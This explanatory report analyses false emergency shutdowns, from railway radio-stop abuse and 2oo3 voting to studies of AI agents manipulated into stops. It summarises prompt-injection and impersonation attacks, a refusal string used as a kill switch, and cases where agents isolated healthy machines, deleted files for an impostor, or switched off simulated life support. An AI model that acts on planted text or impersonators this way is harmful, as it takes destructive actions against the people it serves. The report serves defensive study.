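Extortion works if the attacker can credibly threaten to repeat the stop. A forced trip costs the example plant $0.5 million, so an attacker who has caused one and threatens ten more could demand up to $5 million. The owner's best response is to find and block the route the attacker used, and the threat weakens every day as that work proceeds. Colonial's attackers had a stronger position because they held the company's files, and every day without the pipeline added to the pressure to pay.

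A more dangerous attacker might force a shutdown to bring about the restart that follows. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one serious accident per 1,000 restarts, ten forced trips carry about a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident. This is an unreliable way to cause an explosion, but the attacker does not have to defeat the SIS. The chance would be higher if the crew were tired or in a hurry by the tenth restart.

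Attackers could also use a shutdown as a distraction. It fills the control room with alarms and occupies the most experienced staff for hours, so they may miss an intrusion elsewhere. This is plausible, but there is no evidence of it in any of these cases.

The last motive is to teach staff to ignore the protection. For years, Poland's railway had more than one unauthorised stop signal a day. A driver who has braked for several false signals may be slower to believe the next one, or quicker to move off again. The average delay of about two minutes could mean that crews learned to check false alarms quickly, or that they stopped checking carefully. The delay figures don't show which, and crews who don't check carefully could miss a real emergency.

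### Should an emergency stop require authentication?

Requiring every stop signal to come from a verified sender would make false ones harder to send. The usual objection is that an emergency stop must work immediately for anyone, because seconds matter, credentials get lost, and the person who sees the danger may be a stranger. The machinery standard's rule that a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop reflects this view.

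The argument is persuasive for a button on a machine. It is much weaker for a message that somebody can send from far away.

The radio can authenticate itself in a fraction of a second when the driver presses the button, so authentication need not delay an emergency stop. Requiring the driver to type a password would be too slow. A train at 120 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres every second, so ten seconds of typing would let an approaching train come 330 metres closer.

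Lost credentials are a more serious problem. A digital key can expire, a foreign locomotive may not be registered, and a radio may fail to reach the system that checks it. If the check blocks a genuine stop signal, that is a dangerous failure, and the fault may go unnoticed until an emergency.

How reliable the check has to be depends on the harm from false signals. The Polish figures average about 1,160 minutes of delay a year. At an assumed cost of $100 a minute, that is $116,000. Suppose that genuine radio-stop signals prevent one $50 million accident every ten years, a benefit of $5 million a year. A perfect barrier against false signals would then be worth having only if it rejected fewer than about 2.3 per cent of the genuine ones:

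$116,000 / $5,000,000 ≈ 0.023.

Suppose that once in ten years an attacker could also use false signals to cause as much delay as the faulty update of March 2022. At the same price for delay, each such attack would cost about $12.9 million, which would raise the average annual harm to $1.4 million. Authentication would then be worthwhile even if it rejected more than a quarter of genuine signals, though nobody should accept a check that bad. The case for authentication therefore depends mostly on how much one attacker can stop at once.

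The railway can also decide what happens when a check fails. It might have trains slow down for an unverified signal and stop only for a verified one. This reduces the risk of both disruption and collision, but an attacker could still cause delays, and a slow train may still hit something.

The third premise, that the rescuer may be a stranger, is true of many emergencies. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. The child needs a switch on the oven that works without a password. But only someone in the kitchen can reach that switch, so the child's need for it is not a reason for the oven to accept stop commands from anyone on the internet.

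Strangers who see a danger from a distance need a way to report it. Yellow stickers on Polish level crossings give the crossing's identification number and the emergency number to call if a car is stuck on the tracks. The caller reads out the identification number so that the railway's staff know which line to protect, and the staff order the stop. The caller has the right to recommend a stop, but the right to trigger one belongs to people with verified equipment. Calling takes longer than pressing a button, so this system works best where the call can reach the right person within seconds.

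Requiring physical presence keeps remote attackers away from a button, but it also delays rescuers, who have to travel to it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a guard whose train had stopped on the line had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile to place the last warning charges, which would take about a quarter of an hour. Perez notes that this became impractical as trains ran faster and needed more room to stop. Railways turned to telephones and radio to send warnings faster than a person could walk.

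Analogue radio-stop reaches further than a button, and one signal can stop many trains. But the sender has to be within radio range, which is how officers could catch the man in Wrocław in the act. A command sent over the internet has no such limit. The case for verifying a stop message is stronger the more machines it can reach and the further away its sender can be.

In July 2025 the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the radio link to the device at the rear of American freight trains lacks proper authentication, so an outsider could make a train brake suddenly. The rail industry is developing a replacement, but the change will take years because the equipment has to work on every railway's trains.

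Verifying the sender would not have prevented the shutdowns at Hatch, the refinery or Colonial. At Hatch, the faulty data came from a trusted computer. The refinery's controllers tripped because of an internal fault, and Colonial's supervisor was authorised to order the stop. Authentication works against forged messages and false identities, but false measurements and operators' loss of confidence in their systems need other defences, such as separate networks, independent sensors and a tested way to restart.

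The harm from a stop command also depends on what else the command can do. In a case Perez recounts, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The deletion and the transfer of privileges did the lasting harm. The shutdown alone would probably have been a nuisance, since the owner could have restarted the agent.

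A stop that anyone may trigger should therefore only bring the system to its safe state. Restarting the system, deleting data or changing who is in charge should require proof of identity, because none of these has to happen within seconds to save a life.

In the example plant, this would mean that anyone on site can press a stop button, but only verified devices can send remote stop commands. An AI agent with a shutdown tool would pass that check even when an outsider wrote the text that prompted its request, because the request comes from the agent's own verified account.

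## How AI agents are tricked into emergency actions

If an AI agent uses logs, emails or speech to decide whether there is an emergency, anyone who can add to these inputs can report a false one. The agent may then use its own access to trigger the shutdown, so the attacker doesn't need permission to trigger it directly.

In the example plant, a contractor could use the maintenance log to enter an instruction to shut the plant down, or false evidence of danger, such as a report of a gas smell near the reactor. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the log, since log entries carry no authority. But maintenance logs exist in large part to report danger, so a model that ignored those reports would miss real leaks, and a false report can use exactly the same words as a true one.

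The attacker also benefits from the low threshold for stopping a dangerous process. With the earlier figures, it is worth tripping an unprotected plant if an accident is at least about 1 per cent likely. If a true report of a leak arrives once in ten years and the attacker adds ten false ones a year, about 1 per cent of the reports are true, so an agent that applied the formula perfectly would trip the plant every time. If an SIS with a PFD of 0.01 already covers the hazard, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the agent should stop acting on such reports once the false ones outnumber the true.

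### Real threats and needless containment in OpenSec

On a computer network, the equivalent of an emergency shutdown is a containment action, such as isolating a machine or blocking an account. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often language models take such actions correctly during an attack on a simulated company network.

Another language model plays the intruder and goes through a fixed sequence of stages. It sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to a second machine, reaches valuable data and tries to send the data out. The defending agent has 15 steps to investigate and respond. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account and file a final report. Every scenario contains planted text meant to steer the agent. A program scores the agent's actions against the known facts of the scenario and gives no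 credit for containment that the agent describes but doesn't carry out.

Barnes tested four models for the paper, running 40 episodes on each, and later published results for four more. The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one containment action. The false positive rate is the share of episodes in which it took at least one wrong containment action. The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that the agent took after fetching trusted evidence about the target. The table's last column gives the share of episodes in which the agent acted on the most effective type of planted text, which imitates ordinary security material such as an advisory or a log entry.

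| Model | Took any containment action | Took a wrong one | Actions after trusted evidence | Acted on planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
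| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 25% |

Whenever a model acted, it identified the real threat, but its other actions caused problems. On average, GPT-5.2 took its first containment action at about step 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11.

GPT-5.2's false positive rate of 82.5 per cent is the share of episodes in which it made at least one mistake, not the share of its actions that were wrong. Barnes also reports a "blast radius", the number of wrong containment actions for each correct one. It was between 0.42 and 0.44 for the four models in the paper, so roughly three containment actions in ten were wrong. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode, but this wasn't an error because every episode contained a real intrusion. OpenSec therefore doesn't estimate how often these models would isolate machines on a network with no intrusion, which is what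 a real company's agent would be monitoring most of the time.

Checking the evidence first did not prevent mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up trusted evidence before 72 per cent of its actions, more than any other model, and still took a wrong action in 37 of 40 episodes. The 72 per cent figure shows only how often the agent fetched reliable information about the target before acting, and it may have misread that information.

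### Over-reaction and planted text

Most of the wrong actions don't seem to come from obeying planted text. Barnes sorted that text into three kinds: crude commands to override the agent's instructions, text that imitates security material, and complex messages in several steps or languages. GPT-5.2 acted on these in 0, 25 and 7 per cent of episodes respectively, so together they account for at most 32 per cent of episodes. In about half of all its episodes, GPT-5.2 took a wrong action that the planted text doesn't explain, at least by this measure.

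The measure probably misses some successful attacks. It counts an attack as successful when the agent's action names something, such as a machine or domain, that appeared only in the planted text. Someone who wants to force a needless shutdown would more likely name a real and important server, which also appears in genuine logs. The planted text may also have made models more suspicious in general, which the measure would not count. This can't be checked by comparison because every scenario contains planted text.

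When GPT-5.2 made mistakes unprompted, it tended to isolate the second machine in the intrusion and to block harmless domains that sounded financial or related to personnel. Barnes suggests that it had learned during training which targets usually matter and acted on that instead of the evidence. An attacker who knows a defending agent's habits may not need to plant any instructions. If the agent isolates whatever an intruder appears to have touched, the attacker could get an important server isolated by touching it briefly.

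A model that holds back from acting can miss real attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the two lowest false positive rates, but it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and in each of those the intruder got as far as trying to send the data out. The scoring doesn't penalise missed threats. A correct action earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a limit. DeepSeek 3.2 earned the highest score in the paper despite taking a wrong action in 65 per cent of episodes. When Barnes trained a small model on these scores, it acted wrongly in 70 per cent of episodes, which is no better than most of the models that weren't trained on them.

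How much a wrong action matters depends on its cost. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $1,000 and a successful theft costs $1 million, the agent should isolate any laptop with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, and a few needless isolations per intrusion cost far less than the theft. Needlessly isolating the server that handles a company's payments might cost as much as the theft, but OpenSec counts it as one wrong action, the same as isolating a healthy laptop.

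The paper also has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether a security analyst given the same 15 steps would do better. Forty episodes are enough to separate GPT-5.2's 82.5 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 per cent, but Claude's true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. A difference between rates of 15 and 25 per cent on planted text could easily be chance. The paper lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty it used and doesn't explain how they became 40. If any were repeated, the results are even less certain.

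The prompt may also have encouraged the models to use the containment tools, because it listed every one and gave examples of its use. Barnes found that models acted less readily in earlier, less realistic versions of the set-up. According to the project's leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering by default, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, so the comparison between models isn't entirely fair.

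### Spoken warnings that stop a robot

A robot that listens for spoken warnings can be stopped by anyone it can hear. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this on a simulated household robot. At each decision, a model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the robot's current task, the conversation so far and a transcript from the robot's microphone. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping.

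The attacker could only add a short safety warning to the transcript, as someone might by playing a recording nearby. Without a defence, the four models stopped in 45 to 84 per cent of trials with the five most effective warnings, and in fewer than 0.5 per cent with no warning. Direct orders to stop generally worked better than descriptions of a hazard. Hazard descriptions rarely worked when the model could check them against the picture, and the most effective one described a fault inside the robot, which no camera could see.

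Two different warnings usually worked better than the same warning twice. The next table gives the percentage of trials in which each model stopped.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini 3 Flash | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74 | 38 | 70 | 65 |
| The same one twice | 75 | 36 | 46 | 69 |
| Two different ones | 78 | 66 | 90 | 97 |
| Three different ones | 98 | 79 | 90 | 96 |

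In their summary, Steinberg and Gal say that varied warnings were two to four times as effective as repeated ones. In these results, two different warnings were at most about twice as effective as the same warning repeated, and for Gemini, varying the warning made almost no difference.

Steinberg and Gal hypothesise that the models treat different warnings as separate pieces of evidence for the same emergency. When a model stopped after two different warnings, its written reasoning mentioned more than one kind of signal 63 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent after a repeated warning. A hazard paired with an order to stop also worked slightly better than two orders, although hazards were weaker on their own. The explanation remains a hypothesis because written reasoning may not show what caused the decision.

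Both warnings in the experiment came from one attacker, and the model has little way to learn this from a transcript. The model's reasoning would be sensible if the warnings came from different people, because two workers who independently report smoke and a burning smell are more convincing than one worker who shouts twice.

### Why instructions to distrust warnings fail

Steinberg and Gal tested six defences, each written into the robot's instructions, against an undefended baseline that told the model to trust what it heard. Under the baseline, the models stopped in an average of 68 per cent of trials with the five strongest warnings. Telling them to obey only registered voices reduced this to 58 per cent, a small gain because a model can't recognise a voice from a written transcript. Telling them to check warnings against the picture reduced it to 31 per cent.

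An instruction to treat all audio as unreliable reduced false stops to 12 per cent, and a rule requiring at least three signals within five seconds reduced them to 9 per cent. But under the first instruction, each model responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal found no instruction that both stopped the attack and preserved the response to genuine hazards.

This result partly follows from the design of the test. Genuine and false warnings used the same kind of words, and the model had only a picture to tell them apart. A temperature sensor in the motor could have shown whether the motor was overheating. The experiment is good evidence that rewording the instructions won't solve the problem, but it did not test defences outside the model, such as checking a speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model.

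Some defences turned a stop into a delay. When Qwen3-VL was told to distrust audio, it stopped in only 10 per cent of trials, but in another 88 per cent it acknowledged the warning and did nothing else. Steinberg and Gal count this as disruption too, which brings the total to 98 per cent. But Qwen3-VL often stalled without any attack, and the warnings raised the disruption rate by only about 32 percentage points. Each acknowledgement also takes up just one of the robot's actions, so an attacker would have to keep sending warnings to keep delaying it.

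Longer conversations made stopping more likely. Qwen3-VL's stop rate without defences was 87 per cent over four turns, against 28 per cent for isolated decisions. Once the conversation included responses in which the model had taken the danger seriously, it tended to do so again, whereas a person who heard four false alarms might begin to ignore them.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness, at least in Qwen3-VL, comes from a general tendency to follow instructions and not simply from safety training. They tested a version of the model from which other developers had removed much of that training. It stopped in 14.5 per cent of trials, slightly more often than the original's 13.8 per cent, and was much worse at continuing its task when nobody was attacking it.

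### A stranger with the owner's name

An agent that resists a false claim in one conversation may accept it in another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines for two weeks in February 2026, and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents. One agent shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

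The trick failed at first. The stranger had already made suspicious requests in a shared channel, and when they changed their display name there to the owner's, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID number didn't match. The stranger then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of its earlier suspicions. It judged the stranger by the name and the tone of the messages, and it obeyed.

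Another researcher got the same agent to stop helping other people, without impersonating anyone. The agent had published researchers' names without their consent. This researcher, who was one of those named, complained, rejected each remedy the agent offered and demanded a bigger one. Eventually the agent promised to leave the server and refused to answer other users. The episode ended when its owner sent a single message telling it to stay.

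These cases show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not estimating a rate. They had also set aside the software's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An agent that compared the permanent account number in every channel would have caught the impostor, but that check would not have helped against the researcher who complained under their own name.

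### Text that stops the model itself

A model's developer may also build in a way to stop the model. Anthropic published a test string that made its Claude models refuse to continue, so that programmers could check how their software handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string worked wherever the model read it, including in a web page or a document. Many programs send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the string could keep causing refusals after the model first read it. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed how its models handled the string so that it no longer caused a refusal.

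Before that, Wikipedia editors had used the string as an improvised stop button. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, was writing articles in breach of the site's rules on AI. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an editor posted the string on the agent's discussion page and the agent stopped replying. About a week later it was answering questions there again. Another editor posted the string, but this time it had no effect, and the agent complained about the editor's conduct. The editor found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code in the meantime. Gizmodo reported that the string didn't work, which is true only of the second attempt.

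*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post signed by the agent that was stopped, says that its scheduled sessions ended whenever its software fetched the discussion page, and that it took twelve hours to find out why. An AI agent's account of its own failure is weak evidence, but the difficulty of finding the cause is plausible because Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns programmers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

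The editors had good reason to stop the agent from editing Wikipedia, and they could do so by blocking its account. But the string ended the whole session, including any work unrelated to Wikipedia. Anyone else who could edit the page could also end the session. The operator still had the right to reset the agent, and used it to remove the trigger as well.

Stopping can be a dangerous failure for an agent that checks other people's work. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that a document under review could end the review before any checks had run, and that the result could look like a normal completion. Whoever wrote the document would then have disabled the protection by stopping the agent. A fail-safe design would treat an interrupted review as incomplete and block the document until something else had checked it.

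Changing how one string works doesn't remove this problem, since ordinary refusals can have the same effect, though less predictably. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* described malicious software that opened with text on forbidden subjects, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read on. Conventional scanners could still detect the program. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that a separate filter may cut off the answer even when the model could have recognised the danger. The attack succeeds if the scanning software treats a missing answer as a clean result.

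These are real attempts to stop or divert AI systems. There seems to be no public report of an attacker tricking an AI agent into triggering an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant, but that may only be because few plants have given an agent that power.

### Tests on models from late 2026

OpenSec and the robot study tested models that have since been replaced, and neither has published results for newer ones such as GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. Other tests suggest that some newer models resist planted text much better, but that it still works sometimes.

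Agents still depend heavily on reports from people and other systems. *SecRespond* (2026) compared 23 models on ten simulated networks after a break-in. The models reliably found problems that already had an alert, but struggled to look for others and to repair the damage completely. An attacker who can write or trigger an alert can therefore direct much of such an agent's attention.

Planted text can also prevent an emergency action. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the security systems of a large technology company. Language models screening the alerts removed 90 per cent of the false alarms but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks they screened. They dismissed more when the attacker had written an innocent explanation into a field the models read. If such a model could also order containment, an attacker who can write to that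 field could try to cause a needless shutdown or hide a real intrusion.

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) is the most direct test of whether text alone can make a recent model shut something down. The agent ran the life support of a simulated lunar habitat, with instructions to keep the four crew members alive. After six shifts of normal work, an attacker began sending messages that arrived with the genuine sensor readings, and argued over several shifts that keeping the crew alive was not this agent's job. The attacker could not alter the readings or operate any equipment.

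This differed from a usual emergency shutdown because the messages did not report a danger, and switching off life support leads to an unsafe state. But as in the example plant, the agent could operate the controls and the attacker could only send it messages.

When the agent's instructions described the message channel as a trusted source of assignments, GPT-5.6 switched off life support in 16 of 17 episodes, and its successor, GPT-6, did so in one of 33. Grok 4.7 switched it off in all six episodes with that description, and in none of six when the instructions described the same messages as coming from a peer. Claude Sonnet 5 never switched it off under any description.

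The agents also differed in whether they undid the mistake. GPT-5.6 usually turned the equipment back on after seeing the air get worse, and life support was still off at the end of only one of the 17 episodes. The two Grok versions that Habdank tested reversed a shutdown in only one of 36 episodes combined. Across all the models, the whole crew died in 35 episodes.

In 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent acted before any message had named the equipment. It had accepted a false account of its job and worked out the harmful step itself. A filter for dangerous commands would have found none to block by then.

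Habdank compared the attack with a similar one that asked the agent to skip a harmless check. GPT-5.6 left life support off for at least part of 13 of 17 episodes, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent could see from its instructions that the check was still required, but couldn't verify the claims about its job. The result is still a poor sign for any plan that relies on the model to recognize what is at stake and demand better evidence before a deadly action than a trivial one.

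The agents may not have believed that the crew was real. In 54 of 72 episodes, Grok 4.7 referred to a simulation in its reasoning before the attack began. This disbelief doesn't explain its behaviour well, because it referred to a simulation in five of six episodes under each description of the channel, but switched off life support only when it had been told to trust the messages.

GPT-6's much better result is encouraging but may overstate how well it resists such messages. Habdank tested the new models with the same messages that had worked on older ones, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them. The groups were also small, and no shutdowns in six episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 39 per cent.

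Because the channel has a strong effect, an owner who tells an agent which source to trust also decides who can trigger its emergency actions. In the example plant, if the agent treats the shift manager's messages as orders, anyone who can get into the shift manager's account can stop the reactor.

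## Two-out-of-three voting and common causes of failure

If one sensor or account can stop a plant, an attacker has to compromise only that one. A common remedy is to require agreement among several sources, which engineers call channels. A channel can be a pressure transmitter, a person or an AI agent. Under M-out-of-N (MooN) voting, the plant shuts down when at least M of its N channels signal a shutdown. Two-out-of-three voting is written 2oo3.

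Voting protects against the failure of a single channel, but much less against a cause that affects several channels at once. An attacker has strong reason to look for such a cause.

### How many channels must agree

Kenexis compares four arrangements of the same device. The last column of the table converts the hourly rates into years.

| Rule | PFD | Spurious trips per hour | One spurious trip in about |
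|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.033 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.0014 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.066 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 39,000 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0043 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 13,000 years |

If one channel fails to signal an emergency, the plant won't trip under 1oo1 or 2oo2 voting. A false signal from one channel trips the plant under 1oo1 or 1oo2.

Under two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, a fault in one channel can neither trip the plant nor prevent a trip, but it changes how many of the other two channels are needed. If the faulty channel wrongly votes to trip, either of the others can complete the trip, as in 1oo2. If it cannot vote to trip, both of the others must work, as in 2oo2.

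In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, a 2oo3 vote consists of three pairs of switches (A and B, A and C, B and C) connected in series. Current passes through a pair as long as either of its switches is closed, so the plant trips when both switches in any pair open. Any of the three pairs can open by mistake, so the spurious trip rate is three times that of 2oo2. The switches in any of the three pairs can also both jam closed, which makes the PFD three times that of 1oo2.

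Lundteigen and Rausand set out the general rule that a MooN vote can tolerate N − M silent channels and M − 1 false calls. Tolerating two of each would take five channels and a 3oo5 vote.

A rate of one spurious trip in 13,000 years is suspect because it is based on the assumption that the three channels fail independently. But real channels share a power supply, a maintenance crew and often a manufacturer.

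### What common causes do to the numbers

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several channels fail together. For example, a technician might set all three transmitters to the wrong scale. Ye includes such failures in a formula for the spurious trip rate of a 2oo3 vote:

STR = 6(1 − β)²λ² × MDT + βλ

Here λ is one channel's rate of false calls per hour. β is the share of those false calls that have a common cause. MDT is the mean down time, the average number of hours before somebody repairs a faulty channel.

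The first term covers independent failures. Any of the three channels can fail first, at a total rate of 3(1 − β)λ. The plant then trips if either of the other two fails before the repair is finished, which has a probability of about 2(1 − β)λ × MDT. The first term is the product of this rate and probability. The second term, βλ, covers failures that hit all three channels at once, which voting cannot protect against.

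With λ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a repair time of 72 hours and no common causes, the formula gives Kenexis's figure of 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ spurious trips per hour, about 500 times lower than the rate for one channel. If 5 per cent of the failures have a common cause, the rate rises to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one spurious trip in 490 years. That is only about 19 times lower than the rate for one channel, and common causes then account for 97 per cent of the spurious trips.

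The vote is still worth having. At $0.5 million a trip, false calls cost about $20,000 a year with a single channel and about $1,000 with the vote. Further improvement has to come from reducing β. Even instant repairs would lower the rate of false calls by only about 3 per cent. Adding channels doesn't help much either, because Ye's simplified formula gives a rate of βλ for any vote that requires at least two channels. The PDS method, which Lundteigen and Rausand list among the alternatives, is more pessimistic. It doubles the common-cause term for 2oo3, so the vote would reduce the rate only about tenfold compared with one channel.

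In this example, common causes affect missed trips less than spurious trips. With β at 5 per cent, the PFD of the 2oo3 vote rises from 0.0043 to about 0.0056 under Ye's corresponding formula, an increase of less than a third, while the spurious trip rate rises about 27-fold. This is because a silent channel can stay hidden for months, so two independent faults overlap fairly often even without a common cause. A false call lasts only about three days, so two would almost never coincide by chance.

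The right value of β is uncertain and may differ between failures to close on demand and spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close early, so the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β may not suit spurious trips. Conversely, losing a shared air supply closes every spring-loaded valve at once but doesn't stop any of them from closing in an emergency.

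Voting among sensors also does not reduce spurious trips caused by the rest of the system. In Ye's example, three transmitters vote 2oo3, but there is only one logic solver, and either of two valves can stop the flow. The system's spurious trip rate is the sum of the rates for these three stages. If each valve closed falsely at the rate Kenexis gives for a single device, the two valves would cause nearly 40 times as many spurious trips as the transmitters, even with β at 5 per cent.

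### When the fault is an attack

Suppose an attacker can fool each channel independently with probability q = 0.1. Under 2oo3, the attacker must fool at least two of the three channels to trip the plant, which has a probability of 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³, or 2.8 per cent. If any one channel could trip the plant, the attacker would succeed 27.1 per cent of the time.

An attacker who wants to suppress a needed trip has to silence channels instead. Under 2oo3, the attacker again needs two of the three, because any two working channels can still trip the plant. If silencing a channel is as hard as fooling it, the probability of success is again 2.8 per cent. The next table compares the rules.

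| Rule | Attacker forces a trip | Attacker suppresses a needed trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2oo2 | 1% | 19% |
| 1oo3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3oo3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any of these, if all channels share one weakness | 10% | 10% |

The last row is equivalent to a common-cause failure. If one trick works on every channel or on none, the attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time whatever the voting rule, so three channels protect no better than one. Partial sharing falls between this and full independence. If half of the attacker's chance against each channel comes from a weakness all three share, the attacker succeeds against 2oo3 voting about 5.8 per cent of the time.

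Attackers can also try more than once. If a fooled channel stays fooled and the attacker makes ten independent attempts on each channel, each has a 65 per cent chance of being fooled. The chance of fooling at least two is 72 per cent, so the vote is slightly easier to fool than a single channel. Voting reduces the attacker's chances only while each channel's chance of being fooled is below 50 per cent.

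The owner should therefore investigate as soon as one channel disagrees with the others. Quick repairs made almost no difference to random common-cause failures, but they matter a great deal against an attacker who compromises the channels one at a time.

### Four AI models in a simulated control room

If the voters are AI agents, the value of the vote depends on whether the same attack fools several of them. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents with different roles, all using the same language model, ran the plant together. An attacker sent them messages for up to ten turns, posing as, for example, a regulator, a plant manager or a supplier. The attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant,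 so no judge had to interpret what the agents wrote.

Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7 per cent of sessions, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 in 11.4 per cent, and Gemma 4 in 12.1 per cent. No session defeated all four, but 50, about a third, defeated at least one.

They describe the models' failures as nearly disjoint, which sounds better than independent, but independent failures would give much the same result. If each of four models independently fails 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000, so this is unlikely to happen in 149 sessions.

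The published counts also imply that in 11 sessions exactly two models failed, and in two sessions three did. If the models failed independently at the measured rates, we would expect about nine sessions with more than one failure, and the difference between that and the observed 13 is small enough to be chance. The failures look roughly independent, perhaps with some overlap, which is encouraging for a vote.

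The same counts can be used to estimate roughly how well a 2oo3 vote would have worked. On average across the four possible groups of three models, at least two models in a group were defeated in about 5 per cent of sessions, compared with 11 per cent for a single model. The vote would therefore have roughly halved the attacker's success rate if any two defeated models voted the same way, although they may have made different mistakes.

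Lee and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which an action goes ahead only if every model allows it. None of the 149 sessions would have succeeded under this rule, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. They call the result an upper bound on the rule's benefit. If the rule applied to emergency actions, an attacker who persuaded one model to object could block a shutdown that the plant needs.

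The experiment provides little evidence about forced trips, because Lee and colleagues scored only the loss of a safety function. A team that shut down a healthy reactor at the first suspicious message would have counted as safe.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, and some had been developed against a different model. When the attack generator wrote new messages for each model, it succeeded in 23.7 per cent of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Those sessions were a different set, so the new messages may not account for the whole increase. Voting helps less as each channel gets weaker. If attackers can fool each of three independent voters 30 per cent of the time, they defeat a 2oo3 vote 22 per cent of the time.

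A second opinion from the same model may add little protection. One comparison tested adding an agent as safety adviser, using the same model as the operators, with all the optional safeguards on and the plant running normally. Successful attacks fell from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent on GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser rejected. Each figure comes from a single run of 72 sessions, so the exact values are uncertain.

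### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Research on errors that occur without an attacker is less encouraging than *NRT-Bench*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An owner who replaces weak voters with strong ones will see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will coincide.

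Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every vote counts in full. If φ is 1, any number of models is worth one. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, three models would be worth 1.7, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6.

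All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. An answer was counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, but people disagreed widely on some questions, so a few of the shared errors may have been reasonable answers.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies. Among people, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth 1.2 independent votes, while three people are worth roughly two.

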